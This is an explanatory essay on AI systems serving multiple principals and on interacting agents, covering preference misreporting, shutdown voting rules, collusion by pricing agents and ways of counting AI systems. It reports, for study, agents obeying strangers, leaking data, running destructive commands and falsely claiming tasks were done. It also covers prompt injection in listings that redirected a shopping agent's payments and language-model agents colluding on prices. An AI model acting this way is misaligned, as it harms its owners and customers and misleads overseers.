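They also consider using several systems instead of one. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and groups with different values could each have their own AI. But a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals might conflict.

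### Why people may exaggerate

If people know how a system combines their answers, they may do better by misreporting what they want. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three raters who score an answer from 0 to 10. Their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first rater says 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 that this rater thinks is right. The median, or middle score, stays at 6 either way, so the first rater gains nothing by lying. The drawback is that the median ignores how low the lowest score is.

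Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study the same incentive in an assistance game with one robot and N people. The players no longer share one reward, because the robot tries to maximise the sum of the people's rewards while each person cares only about their own. A person can then gain by acting as if they like something more than they do. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that quickly finds the most rewarding way to mislead one common type of learning robot.

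A theorem by Allan Gibbard limits what designers can do about this. If people's preferences are unrestricted, a method under which no one can gain by misreporting them must allow only two outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among methods of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues get around the theorem by making people give something up when they lie. Suppose the family's assistant learns by watching how each person spends one real day of the holiday. A son who pretends to care only about the beach has to spend his day there, even if he would have enjoyed the aquarium. In a simple vote with three people and three options, a voter can gain by lying for a third of the possible preferences. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also receives what they voted for and values it as much as the group's result.

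*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single rater who strategically misreports their preferences can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But a method that removes every incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit with k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The paper's compromise uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. Under some extra assumptions, it leaves only a small incentive to lie, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. These worst-case results don't show how often real raters try to manipulate a model.

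### Experiments that keep disagreement

Researchers working on pluralistic alignment look for ways to train AI systems without averaging away people's differences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, it takes a particular view when asked. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as people in some population would. Developers have to decide whether that population is everyone, one country or a smaller group.

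Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested what happens when training preserves disagreement among raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender. Each answer was rated on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85.3 per cent of cases. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

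Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in different ways. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53 per cent more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Some of the advantage may come from more data, because each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote leaves only one. A model could also become more polite while still reflecting mainly one group's views, so lower toxicity doesn't show that it represents people fairly.

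Keeping every rating doesn't help if people never see an answer they like. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared the preferences of 21 language models with those of 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied much less. If raters see only similar answers, they can't express some of their preferences.

Representing a group faithfully can also conflict with other aims. *PLURAL* (2026) trained models on data from particular countries, which brought the models' answers closer to those countries' average values. For some countries, a closer match on gender roles could mean that the model endorses unequal rights to work for men and women.

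Another approach gives each person an AI representative. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to help divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. Each person tried three procedures:

- joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public;
- giving an interview to an AI agent, which then took part in the discussion for them;
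- giving an interview to a single AI model, which wrote the budget alone.

Most people preferred taking part themselves to having a representative, and a representative to the single model. A representative closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. But the other members of each group were simulated, so the study can't show how five real people with opposing interests would judge the result.

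Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which every agent represented a simulated person. They measured each agent's influence by how much of the final budget matched what its person had wanted. People got more of what they wanted when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later, or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. Asking for specific numbers also helped, and honest numbers helped more than exaggerated ones.

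### Who may stop a shared system

People who share an AI system also need a rule for switching it off. Critch and Krueger mention two possibilities. A shutdown could require the agreement of all the stakeholders, which would let any one of them block it, or any one stakeholder could order it.

Suppose five overseers check a system independently. Each recognises a real danger 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe system 5 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each rule would stop the system, with a majority vote for comparison.

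| Who must agree to stop | Stops a dangerous system | Stops a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | about 1 time in 3 million |
| Any three | 94% | 0.1% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 23% |

Requiring unanimity would leave a dangerous system running two times out of three. Letting any one overseer stop it is the safest rule if a mistaken shutdown does little harm, but a system that stopped after nearly a quarter of all checks would be useless for running a hospital. The majority rule does well here partly because the overseers judge independently. If all five rely on the same misleading report, they may all miss the danger, whichever rule they use.

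Critch and Krueger compare the right to stop a system with the power of a hiring committee member, whose objection, if strong enough, will usually get a candidate rejected. They suggest that two institutions worried about each other's AI could each give the other some control over their own. The simplest way to share control is to require passwords from several people before a system runs. The parties could also divide a trained system into parts and each hold one.

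Anyone who can stop a system can also threaten to stop it. Bob could use this threat to demand half of a red cake, and a company could use it to win concessions from everyone who depends on a shared system. Critch and Krueger would give the power to stop a system only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make that power revocable. They also see the danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. One compromise would be to let any party pause the system briefly but require a majority to keep it off.

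### Developers, business customers and users

People already share AI systems with other principals every day. An airline's booking assistant serves the company that developed the model, the airline and the passenger. The developer wants it to follow safety rules, the airline wants to sell its own seats, and the passenger wants the cheapest seat on any airline. The developers Anthropic and OpenAI handle many such conflicts by setting a ranking of whose instructions take priority. This is like giving the principals extremely unequal weights, because the passenger's wishes count only where the developer and the airline allow it.

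This kind of ranking doesn't settle disagreements among the users themselves. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues see two conflicts here. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like a normal person while its users mainly wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted a kind of entertainment that other users didn't. The pranksters gained influence by sending extreme messages in large numbers.

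The three parties also have different powers to stop the assistant. A passenger can end their own conversation, the airline can take the assistant off its website, and the developer can withdraw the model from every business that uses it. A passenger who thinks the assistant is treating other passengers badly can complain but can't stop it.

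## Many people delegating to many AIs

An airline passenger who doesn't trust a shared assistant can use her own agent, and so can everyone else. Each agent then has a different owner, and nobody is in charge of the whole group or decides how much each owner's wishes count. In the one-owner teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, a manager could appoint a safety lead with authority over every agent's work. Separate owners have no such authority over each other's agents, and they may be competing with each other.

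### A pricing game

Ana and Rui own similar hotels in Lisbon, and each uses an AI agent to set room prices. Every week, the agents simultaneously choose whether to hold or cut their prices. The table gives the weekly profits in thousands of pounds, with Ana's first.

| | Rui's agent holds | Rui's agent cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana's agent cuts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the agents play only once, and each acts only to maximize its owner's profit. If Rui's agent holds, Ana's agent earns her 4 by cutting and 3 by holding. If Rui's agent cuts, Ana's agent earns her 2 by cutting and 1 by holding. Cutting is better for Ana in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Rui. So both agents cut, and each owner gets 2 when both could have had 3.

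Neither agent made a mistake or betrayed its owner. As in the traveller's dilemma, better one-to-one alignment wouldn't help. Game theorists call Ana and Rui's game a prisoner's dilemma. The two cuts form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

The agents will usually meet again next week, which gives them a reason to hold. Suppose each agent values next week's profit at δ times this week's, where δ is between 0 and 1, and responds to a cut by cutting in every later week. If both agents always hold, each earns its owner

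3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that cuts now earns 4 once and 2 in every later week:

4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Holding the high price pays at least as well as undercutting when the discount factor δ is 1/2 or more. Two patient agents can therefore keep prices up without communicating, while each serves only its owner.

That is good for Ana and Rui but bad for their guests. Together the hotels earn £6,000 a week when both agents hold their prices and £4,000 when both cut them. If the same guests come either way and the hotels' costs don't change, the guests pay the extra £2,000. In practice, higher prices would also keep some people from coming. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as AI agents cooperating "in an undesired manner". The guests would object to this cooperation and the owners would not, so whether it fits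 the definition depends on whose wishes count.

### Rules for other people's AI systems

Ana can't retrain Rui's agent, and the guests can't retrain either one. Critch and Krueger's four research directions for multi/multi delegation concern what people can do about AI systems that affect them but belong to someone else.

One direction is to develop criteria for when outsiders should oversee an AI developer. Critch and Krueger want to know what resources a research group would need to build a prepotent system, one that could transform the Earth and that nobody could stop. A group with those resources would have to register and accept audits, so that outsiders could learn how its systems work. Some American farm regulations already apply only above a certain land area or amount of stored fuel, and AI regulations could use similar thresholds for data, communication bandwidth or computing power.

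The right thresholds are hard to find without building dangerous systems to test them. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, where researchers can measure how much extra speed or memory allows one program to dominate another. They eventually want a theory that predicts the winner without running the contest. They also see ways this could backfire. Developers might stay just below the threshold for an audit, just as drivers tend to drive close to the speed limit. Publishing what it takes to build a prepotent system could also help people who want to build one.

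Another direction, social contract learning, would teach AI systems to respect a society's unwritten rules. In Critch and Krueger's example, Alice and Bob work for different companies and go on a date. Alice offers to have her company buy products from Bob's at an inflated price. Bob's company would profit, and he may not know what the law says, but he declines because Alice would be acting in bad faith towards her employer. Similarly, a self-driving car has to protect its own passenger well enough to keep the customer, while respecting other cars and not adding to traffic jams.

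*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where such rules could save lives. After an earthquake, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a delivery company have to deliver medical aid together. All four organizations want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent serves its principal perfectly, the aid may not reach the people who need it most.

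In the pricing game, an agent that had learned the norms of fair competition would refuse to keep prices up, even though its owner could earn £1,000 a week more if both agents did so. The owner would have a reason to alter or replace it. Critch and Krueger therefore also call for "reimplementation security", which would prevent individual owners from modifying AI systems in ways that make the whole group less safe. They compare this to employers testing staff for drugs so that nobody with access to the company's bank account has impaired judgement.

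One method is program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that people can use a program but can't work out how it operates. Developers could also limit how many of their staff can read the full code of a powerful system, and monitor who has enough hardware to reverse-engineer it. These measures do little for open-weight models, which outsiders can download and retrain. They could also be dangerous if they worked too well, because an AI system that resisted correction could use the same techniques to stop people from repairing it.

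### Programs that read each other's code

Ana can publish her agent's code before the agent acts, which she couldn't do with her own mind. This makes a different kind of agreement possible. Suppose Ana and Rui each submit a program that can read the other's code before choosing a price. Both programs use the same rule, which is to hold the price if the other program is identical and cut it otherwise.

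The programs match, so both hold and each owner earns 3. If Ana switches to any other program, Rui's will cut, and she will earn 2 at most. Rui is in the same position, so neither owner gains by replacing their program. Critch and Krueger call this a "program equilibrium", after a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player wants to change their move. A program equilibrium applies the same condition to the programs that choose the moves, so no player wants to replace their own program even after seeing the other player's. When the pricing game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to cut. If the agents can read each other's code, holding can be stable too. Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because cutting also remains stable. If both owners had programs that always cut, neither would gain by replacing theirs.

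The matching rule is fragile because a single extra comma in one program would make both cut. A more flexible program could predict the other's choice by running a copy of it, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Critch avoided this problem with programs that look for proofs. Each holds if it can prove that the other will hold, and otherwise cuts.

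This might also seem to go round in circles, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. Let B be the statement that both programs hold. The argument has two steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of B. Each program would then find a proof that the other holds, so both would hold and B would be true. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove that if B is provable, B is true.
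2. Löb's theorem says that whenever a logical system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof of B, the programs find it, and both hold.

Critch's version of the theorem covers programs that have limited time to search for proofs. The programs no longer have to be identical, and a program that always cuts can't exploit them, because no sound proof could show that it will hold.

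*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* noted in 2025 that many results on this kind of mutual transparency were still theoretical. Language models are much harder to reason about than a program with one rule, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. An owner could also publish one program and run another, so the method needs some safeguard against modification. If the method did work, Ana and Rui's guests would face a cartel that neither hotel had any reason to leave.

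### Roles that people could keep

People can't show anyone their code, which could put them at a disadvantage among agents that can. Critch and Krueger say a business might also replace a person with software because the person may be too slow or may make worse decisions. Their example is a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients, while her competitors pay firms that specialise in search rankings to write theirs. She hands over the layout, then the headlines and finally the writing, after which she has no role in her own blog.

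The last of the four directions is to look for human-compatible equilibria, meaning economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with an AI system. A trivial example is a game that rewards only players who prove they are human. Critch and Krueger ask whether there are any others.

Their informal definition has three parts: a human H, an AI system Q, and a program P that models how H makes decisions. H and Q are in a human-compatible equilibrium if

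- P and Q are in a program equilibrium;
- the way P plays against Q is an excellent prediction of how H plays against Q.

For instance, Rui might set his own prices while Ana uses an agent. If a program predicted Rui's choices well, Ana's agent could examine the program and find that, according to it, Rui would hold his price as long as the agent did. The agent could then cooperate with Rui even though it can't read his mind. This cooperation would depend on the prediction staying accurate, so it could end if Rui panicked during a bad week and cut his price.

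Critch and Krueger hope this would keep people from being shut out of an economy of highly cooperative machines, as they are in the production web. They warn that the same research could help someone build networks of AI systems that work smoothly with one another but badly with people.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Problems like these now belong to the field of cooperative AI, whose agenda Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020. The field mainly studies how to build AI systems that help people, AI agents or both to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, also covers cases where agents shouldn't cooperate. It distinguishes three kinds of failure by what the agents want and whether they should cooperate.

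Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. Each model learned its own country's rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

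Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals end up with one result although another available result would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This definition covers overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits. In an experiment called GovSim, groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Researchers tested 15 language models, and the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

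Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. German petrol stations began to use adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations.

The same event can count as a success or a failure depending on who is included. When Ana's and Rui's agents both cut prices, the outcome is a conflict between the two hotels, because both could have earned more. If the guests also count as parties, the outcome isn't a conflict in this sense, because higher prices would leave the guests worse off.

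Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, since more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that clash with what other people want. They list seven factors that make all three failures more likely:

- information asymmetries, such as a seller knowing more than the buyer about the state of a used car;
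- network effects, where a small change in how agents are connected alters what the whole group does;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents that behave badly;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents can't make promises that others believe;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
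- multi-agent security, meaning new ways to attack groups of agents or to attack with them.

Even simple programs can create feedback loops. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon repeatedly reacted to each other's prices and drove the listed price of a biology textbook up to $24 million.

### Experiments where agents served their owners badly

Groups of agents can fail because some agents are disloyal or make mistakes, but some failures would remain even if every agent served its owner perfectly. Several recent experiments with language models help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

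Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, lasting memory, file access and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes helpfully and sometimes as attackers. The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Agents also passed unsafe habits on to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't.

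Most of these failures, such as obeying a stranger against the owner's interests or giving the owner false reports, are failures of one-to-one alignment and would disappear if every agent served its owner perfectly. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

Mistakes can do as much damage as disloyalty. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular Mexican dishes, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met all of these requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the agent paid, and a purchase that missed any of them was worth nothing to the customer.

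Shopping agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also cut customers' total benefit, by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

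One reason may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. In a test with three offers, they chose the first 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues found that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one market. In a market like this, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

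Some businesses also put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them, but hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives between agents and their owners. The shopping agents therefore had intent alignment but lacked impact alignment. To fix this, the agents would need to compare every offer competently, not become more loyal. Competent comparison would also remove the reward for replying first. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these weaknesses may have shrunk.

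### A market where some agents bargained better

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. The agents then bargained for a week without checking back with them. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

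Anthropic also ran three practice markets and didn't tell participants which of the four markets was real. In two of the practice markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

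People who had the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

A Haiku agent can do its best for its owner and still get a worse price, so loyalty alone wouldn't close this gap. Equally skilled agents would close it, but not all owners can afford the same model, and people who don't notice a disadvantage have no reason to switch. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so strangers with more at stake might bargain harder.

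### Pricing agents that served their owners well

Economists have tested language models in a situation close to Ana and Rui's. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents to maximise their firms' long-term profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or price wars, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round).

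The wording of the instructions affected pricing more than the people who wrote them might expect. When the opening paragraph repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices up. They returned a run to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. After this change, the agent set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

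Real competitors rarely use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and varied how much each agent could see of its rival's past prices. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and none knew the formula for demand.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
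|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience fit the calculation for Ana and Rui, in which holding the price is profitable only if an agent gives enough weight to later weeks. An agent with less data can't reliably tell when its rival has cut its price, so its threat to retaliate is weak. A difference in model size barely lowered prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The rise in prices with three sellers is harder to explain, since economists usually expect more competitors to lower prices. The expected drop appeared only with four and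 five sellers.

The way a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market, though some need millions of rounds to get there. Language models playing against copies of themselves could keep prices high when they received both sellers' recent prices and chose a new price each round. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the models received only summaries of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds.

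When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes posted a high price and the other learned to charge a little less. Both could then keep their prices above cost, even though they never settled on a single price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but think competition authorities should be concerned.

These problems would remain even if every agent served its owner perfectly. The sellers earned more because their agents served them well, and the cost fell on customers, who had no agent in the market. The harm was worse when agents gave more weight to future profits, which an owner would normally want them to do. Customers therefore need outside protection, such as the limits on data sharing between competitors that Keppo and colleagues discuss. As Bichler and colleagues point out, an auditor would need to know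 what information the agent receives and how often it changes its prices, in addition to inspecting the model and its instructions.

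## Objections to sorting delegation by number

One objection to sorting delegation by number alone is that it groups together cases with different outcomes. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents kept prices well above the competitive level, but two short-sighted agents didn't. Both cases are multi/multi delegation, with the same numbers of sellers and AI systems. A regulator can learn from that label that the agents have different owners, but not whether customers are paying too much.

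### When a company is one stakeholder

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one stakeholder if an AI system can model it as a single human, and they leave open when that is possible. Good organisation isn't always enough. Suppose a software company's three directors rank what its coding agents should put first:

- the first director ranks speed, then cost, then safety;
- the second ranks cost, then safety, then speed;
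- the third ranks safety, then speed, then cost.

Two of the company's three directors put speed ahead of cost, two put cost ahead of safety, and two put safety ahead of speed. The directors all accept majority rule, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking represents the company. An agent that asked the board to choose between two aims at a time could never reach a final ranking.

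Company law suggests a way to defend the category. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on telling AI agents apart, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that the law treats a corporation as one actor although its shareholders, managers and employees keep changing. A court can hold the corporation responsible even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. An AI system could likewise treat any institution with an authorised way of giving orders as one stakeholder. This would settle whose orders count, but the system may still need to know which director wanted what to interpret an unclear order.

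A company can be one stakeholder for some decisions and several for others. Three directors who disagree on other matters might agree completely on a travel budget. Useful classifications often have vague boundaries like this, and the problem is manageable as long as people apply the label to a particular decision.

### Which unit to count as one AI system

AI systems are harder to count. Under the test of operational separation, a thousand copies of one model that exchange little information count as a thousand systems, even though they have the same weights and may all make the same choices. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares such cases to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, but they all grow from one root system, and by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth.

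The choice of unit can change what a sensible agent does. Suppose Ana's and Rui's hotels set prices with copies of the same model, and let q be the chance that the copies make the same choice. If Ana's copy treats its own choice as evidence about Rui's, its expected profits for one week, in thousands of pounds, are

hold: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

cut: 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

Holding the price is better when q is above 3/4. Sufficiently similar copies could therefore keep prices high in a single round without exchanging messages or reading each other's code. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way, since Ana's choice doesn't cause Rui's. Current models also don't reliably benefit from being copies. In the Cat & Dog game, GPT-5.2 failed to use a meaningful code even after researchers told it that its partner was identical.

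Philosophers have proposed several units for counting AIs. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can move between chips in different data centres. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) adds two candidates based on personas, the characters a model can adopt. The first is a mind that lasts only while one persona is active in a conversation, so a single conversation can contain several minds. The second is the machinery in the model that produces a persona, so the same mind can appear in many conversations. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's more sceptical argument that there is no continuous mind behind a character, because several models may help to produce it in one conversation.

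Personas can also disappear without anyone noticing. In February 2026, after repeated automated checks, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and referred to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026) studied the effect in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* by removing the system-level anchor that tied agents to their personas. After a stretch of ordinary conversation, only 1 of the 18 agents without the anchor still spoke as its persona, compared with all 17 that kept it. Some of the agents that lost their personas chatted normally while identifying themselves as the underlying software.

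Training can also join or separate systems. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes how developers could reward Claude and GPT as if they were one player, or reward two copies of GPT for their combined answer to a maths problem. Claude and GPT would share a reward but no weights, while the two copies of GPT would share both.

Safety researchers can count systems without first locating a mind. Arbel and colleagues ask the more practical question of whom a penalty must reach to change behaviour. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should count AI agents by their goals.

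Goals are harder to observe than weights or connections, and they may depend on what a model takes itself to be. According to *The Artificial Self*, telling an AI system to identify with something different, such as its weights instead of one conversation, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that the law create a unit, the "A-corp", which is a company run by AI systems and owned by people whose names are public. It acts only through a digital certificate, which an AI manager holds and can give other AI systems limited permission to use. The manager has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. Companies that choose badly should eventually run out of money and computing power, leaving those whose AI systems work towards consistent goals. The proposal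 would give courts something definite to count, but it depends on competition removing the badly run companies before they do serious harm.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting basic computing operations instead of individuals, which avoids deciding where one system ends and another begins. But the count could be the same for one large system and a thousand small ones, even though only the small ones would have to coordinate with each other.

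An advantage of operational separation is that engineers can measure the connections between units without knowing the units' goals. Critch and Krueger offer it as a rough test for their own report and accept that the same machines can be viewed as one system or many. That is a reasonable defence of the test, but it also means that the kind of delegation a deployment involves depends on how someone chooses to count its systems.

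### One deployment under several counting rules

The choice matters a great deal for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which can direct a swarm of up to 100 subagents. Suppose three software companies each use it to rewrite a program, each with one orchestrator and 100 subagents, and the agents exchange only short messages.

| Counting rule | One company's use | All three companies' use |
|---|---|---|
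| Operational separation | 101 systems: single/multi | 303 systems: multi/multi |
| Shared goals | 1 system: single/single | 3 systems: multi/multi |
| Shared weights | 1 system: single/single | 1 system: multi/single |

The same software doing the same work can fall under any of the four kinds, depending on how we count the AI systems and how many customers we include. The sorting becomes more complicated if we also count Moonshot, which has its own rules for the model, as a stakeholder.

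Each rule has a use. Operational separation shows where messages can get lost between agents. Shared weights show how far a flaw could spread, because one weakness in K2.5 might affect all 303 agents. Shared goals show who might compete, for example if the three teams needed the same scarce computing power.

None of these rules gives the number of companies that can cut off access. K2.5 is an open-weight model, and Fireworks hosts its own version. If one customer used Fireworks and the other two used Moonshot, no single company could stop all 303 agents, although every agent had the same weights. Anyone who calls a deployment "multi/single" therefore needs to say which rule they used and what they want to find out.

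### Who gives orders to whom

Even an agreed count leaves out how the parties are related. If every agent takes orders from exactly one party, one person and nine interchangeable agents can form 719 different chains of command, all of which count as single/multi delegation. These range from all nine agents reporting directly to the person to all nine forming a single line under the person.

Two chains with the same numbers can carry opposite risks. Suppose the traveller's flight agent and budget agent each misjudge one ticket in ten, independently. In one chain, the budget agent must approve every ticket the flight agent chooses. In the other, the flight agent buys the tickets it chooses and passes the rest to the budget agent, which can buy any of them.

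| Arrangement | Bad ticket bought | Good ticket missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents must approve | 1% | 19% |
| The second agent can buy what the first rejects | 19% | 1% |

Experiments support the same conclusion. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the number of agents at nine when they made one coder the safety lead. Changing that role alone was effective with three of the five models, though the results were uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

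Differences in power matter as well. In Anthropic's employee market, each person had one agent, but people whose agents used the stronger model got better prices. Interests can also conflict to different degrees, and Carichon and colleagues classify agents on that basis: those that share a goal, those whose goals partly differ, and those that can succeed only if others fail.

Critch and Krueger were aware of this gap. One of their single/multi research directions is to find better descriptions of relationships between AI systems than "cooperative" and "competitive". Their example is two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who send out a weekly newsletter. Alice insists on checking it first, which Bob thinks is unnecessary. She may doubt his judgement or his loyalty, or she may trust him and only want others to know that she approved it. Bob would need to respond differently in each case, even though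 the number of people is the same.

A fuller scheme would show the relationships between the parties. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) represents delegation as a graph whose points are users, agents, subagents, tools and supervisors. Each line between them is an act of delegation that carries goals, context, authority and accountability. The graph provides the numbers as well as the relationships, which can't be worked out from the numbers alone.

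The most serious objection to the taxonomy is that the number of AIs and overseers can show that a coordination problem is possible, but the size of the danger, and often the remedy, depends on the relationships among them.

### Parties that the counts leave out

The taxonomy has no place for an AI system as principal, although orchestrators now choose other agents and write their instructions. It also leaves out people who take orders from AI. Ride-hailing software, for example, assigns trips to drivers and sets the standards for judging their work, and a growing body of research links such systems to stress and worse jobs. Critch and Krueger's count includes the company as a stakeholder, but not the driver who carries out the task. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, allow the delegator and the recipient each to be human or AI.

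Some AI systems may serve nobody, or serve someone who won't admit it. *How to Count AIs* opens with a fictional household in 2030 whose AI agents have connected it to a defence contractor's network without permission. The records identify the agent that authorised the connection, but nobody claims to own that agent. Critch's extra categories, zero/single and zero/multi, don't cover this case because they classify research problems that can be stated without humans.

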